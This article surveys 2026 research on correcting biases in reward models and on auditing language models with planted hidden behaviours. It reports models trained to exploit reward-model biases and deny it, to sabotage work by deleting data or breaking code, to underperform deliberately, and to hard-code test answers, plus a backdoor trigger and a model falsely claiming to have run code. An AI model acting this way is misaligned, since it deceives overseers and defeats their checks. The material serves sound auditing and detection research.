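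*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) builds the rewriting test into the autoencoder. For example, it trains one feature to follow natural differences in length and uses lengthened and shortened answers to set that feature's direction. This makes the features' names more trustworthy, but researchers have to choose the attributes in advance, so the method no longer discovers unexpected ones.

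In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) avoid having to interpret hidden features. They turned the written principles for Anthropic's Claude models into 329 separately scored behaviours and built a reward from a weighted sum of 89 of them. The weights, which came from rankings by AI models, rewarded sycophancy. After the researchers changed the sycophancy weight to a penalty, the models they trained were much less sensitive to users' opinions. In another experiment, with gender-biased preference labels, ordinary reward models largely copied the bias, while the weighted sum passed on much less of it because it could learn only from the listed behaviours.

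### What corrections cost

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model by removing one direction from its internal representation h of an answer:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

Here p is the unit vector from the average representation of short answers to that of long answers to the same questions. After the correction, the reward can no longer depend on that direction. The five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the correction for length and did not change after the correction for expressions of doubt. The method failed for agreement with the user, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm.

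An average can hide what a correction costs on particular kinds of answers. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared three corrections on pairs in which the better answer was also the more stylish one and on pairs in which it was the less stylish one. These are the results for one reward model, FsfairX:

| Correction | Better answer is more stylish | Better answer is less stylish | Overall |
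|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Locally weighted regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neuron editing | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Locally weighted regression estimates how the reward changes with length and subtracts that part. Overall accuracy stayed the same, but the reward model now made most of its errors on the pairs it used to judge well, so the correction replaced one bias with its opposite. The fixed penalty gained more accuracy than it lost. Shinoda and colleagues' own method, which holds the neurons most correlated with style at their median values, barely lowered this model's accuracy but also barely reduced its bias. On a smaller reward model, it raised accuracy on the less stylish pairs from 45.7% to 47.6%.

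*BIASREDUCER* achieves larger gains by editing the last layer of the reward model. For each attribute, it uses the edit that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on separate preference data within a fixed limit. Average accuracy across five reward models rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three tests. But the tests concentrate on cases where superficial features mislead a reward model, so a model that had come to penalize those features could also score well. The table above shows why a correction needs testing on both kinds of pair.

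### When a bias moves instead of disappearing

A correction can pass such tests and still harm the assistant trained with it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a strong reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. They repeated the training four times at each of three penalty strengths.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
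|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the assistant became more confident and less accurate. Expressions of doubt add tokens, and reward models tend to score them lower, so leaving them out is an easy way to raise the score. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have called the correction a success. The experiment used one small assistant and one reward model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

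Benchmarks for reward models cannot rule out this kind of shift, because they use a fixed set of answers. Training changes which answers the assistant gives:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward/λ)

where λ is again the strength of the penalty. The outcome therefore depends on the assistant as well as on the reward. If an assistant's short answers are mostly overconfident, a penalty on length will make it more overconfident. If its short answers are plain and correct, the same penalty may do no harm. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction can get identical benchmark results in both kinds of case, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer.

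They also retested locally weighted regression on five reward models. Over all prompts together, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 in absolute terms, but that figure mixes easy questions that need a sentence with hard ones that need a page. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones compared with each other during training, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers. For three of them, the link between length and reward was stronger than before the correction.

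Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to show that the bias had not moved elsewhere. They advise developers to try a corrected reward on at least two different assistants and to measure the length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers as well as their correctness.

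## Testing audit methods on models with planted biases

When an audit finds nothing, either the model has no bias or the audit missed it. To measure how often a method misses a bias, researchers need models whose biases they already know. They therefore plant a bias in a model and ask auditors who do not know what it is to find it. Inserted lesions and seeded errors work the same way, but a planted bias is in the model itself and may affect only its answers to certain prompts. AI researchers call a model with a planted bias a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

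### Detection rate, false alarms and effort

The detection rate is the share of audits of biased models that identify the planted bias. The false alarm rate is the share of audits of clean models that report a bias. Measuring it requires mixing clean models, called decoys, in with the biased ones. Effort covers the auditors' time, the number of prompts they send, and their access, which can range from a chat window to the model's training data and internal numbers.

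The detection rate and the false alarm rate both depend on what counts as a detection. *Distill to Detect* (2026) tests auditors on models with hidden preferences and requires the final report to name the preference, such as one for owls or Fanta. A report that the model "seems biased" counts as a failure. The auditors know they are looking for a preference, but not what it concerns. With fewer hints they would presumably find less, so detection rates from tests with different instructions are not comparable.

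### Fifty-two invented biases

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams searched for a fault that another team had planted in a model. That team invented 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, on documents that presented these biases as facts, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and held out the other five.

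The model also exploited biases that it had not been trained to exploit. The only connection between adding chocolate to omelettes and the other behaviours is the documents' claim that reward models score them all highly, so the researchers who trained the model concluded that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it never to admit to this objective.

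The four teams first investigated freely. The organisers then gave each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of everything else the model did for the same reason. Three teams answered correctly after finding the small part of the training data that described the biases, which let them read the full list or ask the model for it. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed.

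The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The team prompted the model with the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and used a sparse autoencoder to see which internal features became active. One of these features was most active on the training documents about reward-model biases. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining* that not every team succeeded, even after tens of researcher-hours.

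The researchers later found the documents just as easily by typing the same sentence into an ordinary semantic search of the training data, so the 90-minute result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that the team had extracted knowledge the model was hiding. The autoencoder was more useful than search when the auditor started from a symptom. A search for the omelette recipe returned only other recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model biases. Switching those features on and off changed whether the model added chocolate, which is evidence that they caused the behaviour.

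The game had only four teams, so the importance of data access is uncertain. If one team had failed for some unrelated reason, there would have been a one-in-four chance that it was the team without the data. The game also had no decoys, so it didn't measure the false alarm rate. As Anthropic points out, auditors of a real model can't expect to find a few documents that explain everything wrong with it.

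### The open replication

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the planting with Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download, and published the result. They did not recruit teams, but they tried several techniques from the original study. Two of these avoid the assistant's usual role, in which the model has learned to keep the secret:

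| Technique | Samples that revealed the biases, original model | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the user's next message | 1.2% | Close to 0% |
| The model continues a description of "the assistant" | 11.4% | Close to 0% |

Even a rate of 1.2% is useful to an auditor, because 100 samples have a 70% chance of containing at least one that reveals the secret. In the replication, both techniques worked until the researchers trained the model to resist questioning. That training used only conversations in which the model answered as the assistant, but it also stopped the leaks in the other roles. A technique that works on one model can therefore fail on another with the same planted biases.

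Sheshadri and colleagues found one internal feature that was active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. The feature was also active on the documents about reward models. But in the original Llama model it responds mostly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor who noticed it might not have guessed what it meant.

### Picking saboteurs out of a group

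In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two versions without this training as decoys. Petri, a program that turns written instructions into long test conversations, produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who had not been told which models were which, then had two hours to classify all five.

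Bowman got all five right, giving each of the three saboteurs a probability above 97% and each of the two decoys one below 50%. With so few cases, however, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% and the false alarm rate as high as 78%, at 95% confidence.

Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only the most blatant saboteur. Individual transcripts almost always showed what the other two were doing, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. This was because the decoys also sometimes misbehaved in unrelated ways. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Auditors should therefore look at the worst cases as well as the average.

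These models had not been trained to conceal their sabotage. Kocher and colleagues describe a harder game from 2025, in which auditors examined five models, of which two deliberately underperformed on certain tests and three were decoys. The auditors classified only one correctly.

### AuditBench

Human auditors can't repeat an audit with fresh eyes, because they already know which behaviour was planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI agent that can start afresh as often as necessary. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, among them flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.

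The researchers made four versions of the model for each behaviour, 56 in all. Two of the four learned the behaviour from transcripts of conversations that demonstrated it, and two from synthetic documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess to the behaviour. In each pair, one model learned only from examples of answers that concealed the behaviour, while the other also received a penalty for answers that revealed it.

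The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, which makes 896 runs per tool. These are some of the results:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
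| Chat and text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these three techniques, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a question. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. Neither technique improved on ordinary chat when the agent wrote the prompts itself. The large gains came when a second language model generated many varied prompts and returned all the results together.

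One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The agent rarely found this behaviour through chat, because it had no reason to mention an employer. Another tool made the audited model write the user's messages. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared the feedback the model gave to different people. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

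Tools that inspect or alter a model's internals gave mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and received no penalty for confessing, the five tools of this kind raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the penalty, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. For individual behaviours, the gain was sometimes large. With chat alone, the agent discovered a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 runs. It did so in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal numbers. With each of two prompting tools, it did so in 15.

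An overall success rate also hides which behaviours a tool finds:

| Planted behaviour | Chat only | With Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |

Petri is much better than chat at finding one kind of bias, though it looks worse overall. An auditor could run the agent once with each set-up. If the outcomes of the two runs were independent, at least one run would find the first behaviour about 97% of the time and the second about 74% of the time.

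AuditBench does not measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent always submits ten guesses. Llama also already had some quirks before the researchers planted any. An agent that reported one of these instead of the planted behaviour would fail the test, even though the fault was real.

### From evidence to a correct answer

A tool that produces good evidence may not improve an audit, because the agent still has to use the tool, recognise the relevant part of its output and draw the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues call the loss at these steps the tool-to-agent gap.

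The simplest cause was that the agent never used the tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion with the agent's own prompts. Runs offering this tool succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the same technique reliably revealed with generated prompts.

Other tools distracted the agent. Honesty steering adds a direction associated with honesty to the model's internal numbers, but the steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its limited budget investigating these. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of these runs the agent used its questions to test ideas from the summaries.

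The agents did not always form the right hypothesis, even when they had relevant evidence. One model, when given an impossible programming task, wrote code that just returned the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming-contest problems, which was a strong clue, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries described another model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, which the agents mistook for sycophancy.

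Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and stronger agents may make better use of the same tools. Until someone tests stronger agents, a developer should judge a tool by how many biases the auditors find with it, rather than by whether its output contains the answer.

### The effect of how researchers plant a bias

In AuditBench, how a bias was planted affected the agent's success about as much as which tool it used. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which was trained on documents with no penalty for confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest type, which was trained on transcripts with a penalty for confessing. On that type, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

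The best tool, text completion with generated prompts, led mostly because it worked well on models whose biases were planted by training on documents. It succeeded in 87% and 83% of runs on the two types of model trained this way. Its overall rate was 58%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the other two types. Raw text resembles the documents the first two types learned from, which probably explains the difference. A benchmark with only document-trained models would have put the tool's success rate at about 85%.

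Some of these differences could arise because one method plants a stronger bias than another. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, removed most of this effect. They planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training until nearly all models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to identify the quirks with activation oracles and other tools:

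| How the model acquired the quirk | Correct identifications with an activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the quirk mixed into the developer's normal preference training | 10.8% |
| Imitation of a model trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Imitation of a model trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Imitation of a model trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

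The second row is closest to how a bias might arise in practice, with biased preferences scattered through otherwise normal data. Its detection rate is about a quarter of the average for direct training. The researchers tried changing the order of the training data for one quirk, and it made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain such large gaps. However, these models have only about a billion parameters, and the ranking of the training methods varied between quirks.

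In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases closer to those that worry doctors. Their models tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, choose aggressive treatment for young patients, or choose low doses for Asian patients. The training data included similar cases without the relevant attribute, in which the model had to give the normal answer. An AI auditor received ten of the model's biased answers, questioned the model and described the pattern it saw.

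Over 163 models, the auditor described the race bias best and the age bias worst. It did better when the models' written reasoning mentioned the patient's attribute (rank correlation 0.79). The auditor was therefore partly relying on the reasoning to mention the bias, which it did not do in realistic hiring tests. A paired test doesn't depend on the written reasoning, but the auditor has to suspect the right attribute first.

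Wang and colleagues also found that planting a bias can damage a model. Some published model organisms repeat themselves or give one-word answers where the original model would have explained itself. A damaged model's bias may be easier or harder to find. Among the models with the race bias, the tools found more in those that had kept more of their medical knowledge, while among those with the gender bias, the tools found less in the models that could still chat well. Researchers who report a detection rate should therefore also report how well the model still works after the bias is planted.

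### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Many of these audits examine a model on its own. If a developer has fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further for some purpose, an auditor with access to both versions can look for what changed. Kocher and colleagues' method, Diff Mining, does this with the scores, called logits, that a language model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

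Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the original model

The simplest version of the method has four steps:

1. The auditor takes about 1,000 ordinary web texts and runs both models on the first 30 tokens of each, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, they list the 100 tokens with the largest increase in logit.
3. They count how often each token appears in these lists.
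4. They read the 100 most frequent tokens and look for common subjects.

Logits can show a change long before anyone would notice it in the model's answers. Suppose the logit of "chocolate" is 12 below that of the most likely token in the original model and 9 below it in the fine-tuned one. If the most likely token has nearly all the probability, the probability of "chocolate" rises about twentyfold, from about 0.0006% to 0.012%, but the word would still appear only about once in 8,000 samples.

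Kocher and colleagues applied the method to the replicated model from the 2025 game. The most frequent tokens were forms of "AI", and others included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "atomic". These tokens matched at least a third of the 52 biases, although the auditor had not asked about any of the biases. With Spanish or multilingual texts, the frequent tokens also included colour words, which matched a planted bias about answers in Spanish.

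Matching tokens to biases is easier for someone who has the list of biases. "Chocolate" would give an auditor a good starting point, but "math" could point to many different biases. The actual bias was a preference for answers that reassure the user that maths can be difficult. A more frequent token also shows what the training data were about, which may differ from what the model does. The researchers did test whether the tokens help an auditor, but on other models that were trained on narrow subjects. An AI agent given the tokens identified the subject better than one that could only question the two models, even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant. The researchers have not yet tried the method in a game with blinded teams and decoys.

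Like a paired test, the comparison misses a bias that both versions share. It also requires the logits of both versions, which outside auditors of commercial models often lack. This restriction is serious because Szablewski and colleagues generally got their strongest results from methods that compare a model with a reference version.

### Planted and natural biases

Detection rates on planted biases are useful only if they help predict how well a method will detect natural ones. They could be too high, because planting usually involves short, concentrated training on one subject, which can leave unusually clear traces. They could also be too low, because many of the models are also trained to conceal the bias, while a natural bias such as GPT-4o's sycophancy may be visible to anyone who asks the right questions.

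Wen and colleagues tested one detection method on both kinds of fault. The method uses a probe, a simple formula that classifies a model's internal numbers. To build one, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic recorded these numbers when the answer to "Are you a helpful AI?" was "yes" and when it was "no", and took the difference between the two sets as a direction. They then measured how far the internal numbers for other answers lay along that direction.

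MacDiarmid and colleagues used the probe on a model with a planted backdoor that made it write flawed programs whenever the prompt contained a certain trigger. The probe separated flawed programs from sound ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.993, equivalent to a d′ of about 3.5. Wen and colleagues replaced the fixed direction with a small trained network and tried many settings. Their version also worked well on the backdoored model, but even the best setting was little better than guessing on errors that had arisen during the team's own training on human-like rewards.

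One possible explanation is that a trigger switches the model into a distinct internal state, which a probe can detect. An ordinary mistake need not involve such a state, especially if the model lacks the information to tell that its answer is wrong. Critics of the study found that its models often received incomplete passages or problem descriptions, so they may have lacked that information. The study's results on ordinary mistakes are therefore in dispute. The study still shows that a probe that detects a planted fault almost perfectly may not detect another kind of error at all.

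Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, provide some evidence that a method can work on both. Their idea is that a model with a hidden behaviour needs less training to show it openly than a model that has to learn it from scratch. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples of the behaviour while allowing only a small, random fraction p of the trainable parameters to change, and compute

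R = score for the behaviour with fraction p / score with all trainable parameters

If R is close to 1, the restricted training was enough to bring the behaviour out.

Ten standard prompting attacks could not distinguish the biased model from the clean one in five pairs that differed only in a planted behaviour, but training with 5% of the parameters could. This method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model. The researchers had selected those seven for clearly showing their planted behaviour, which was sensible because an audit cannot find a bias that the model did not learn.

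They then tested the method on faults that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Another team's large automated search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that make the model attack the user angrily or recommend hard drugs. With p at 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. The method also distinguished Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, from two models that do not.

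Another possible reason the comparison behaviours were harder to bring out is that developers train models specifically not to abuse users or recommend drugs. That training could resist a small amount of fine-tuning even if the tendency were present. The Gemma comparisons, answering in Greek and constantly mentioning birds, avoid this problem. The auditor also has to guess the behaviour in advance to write the examples. The right value of p varies, and training too many or too few parameters hides the difference. Kane and colleagues had too few natural cases to establish how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that is not there.
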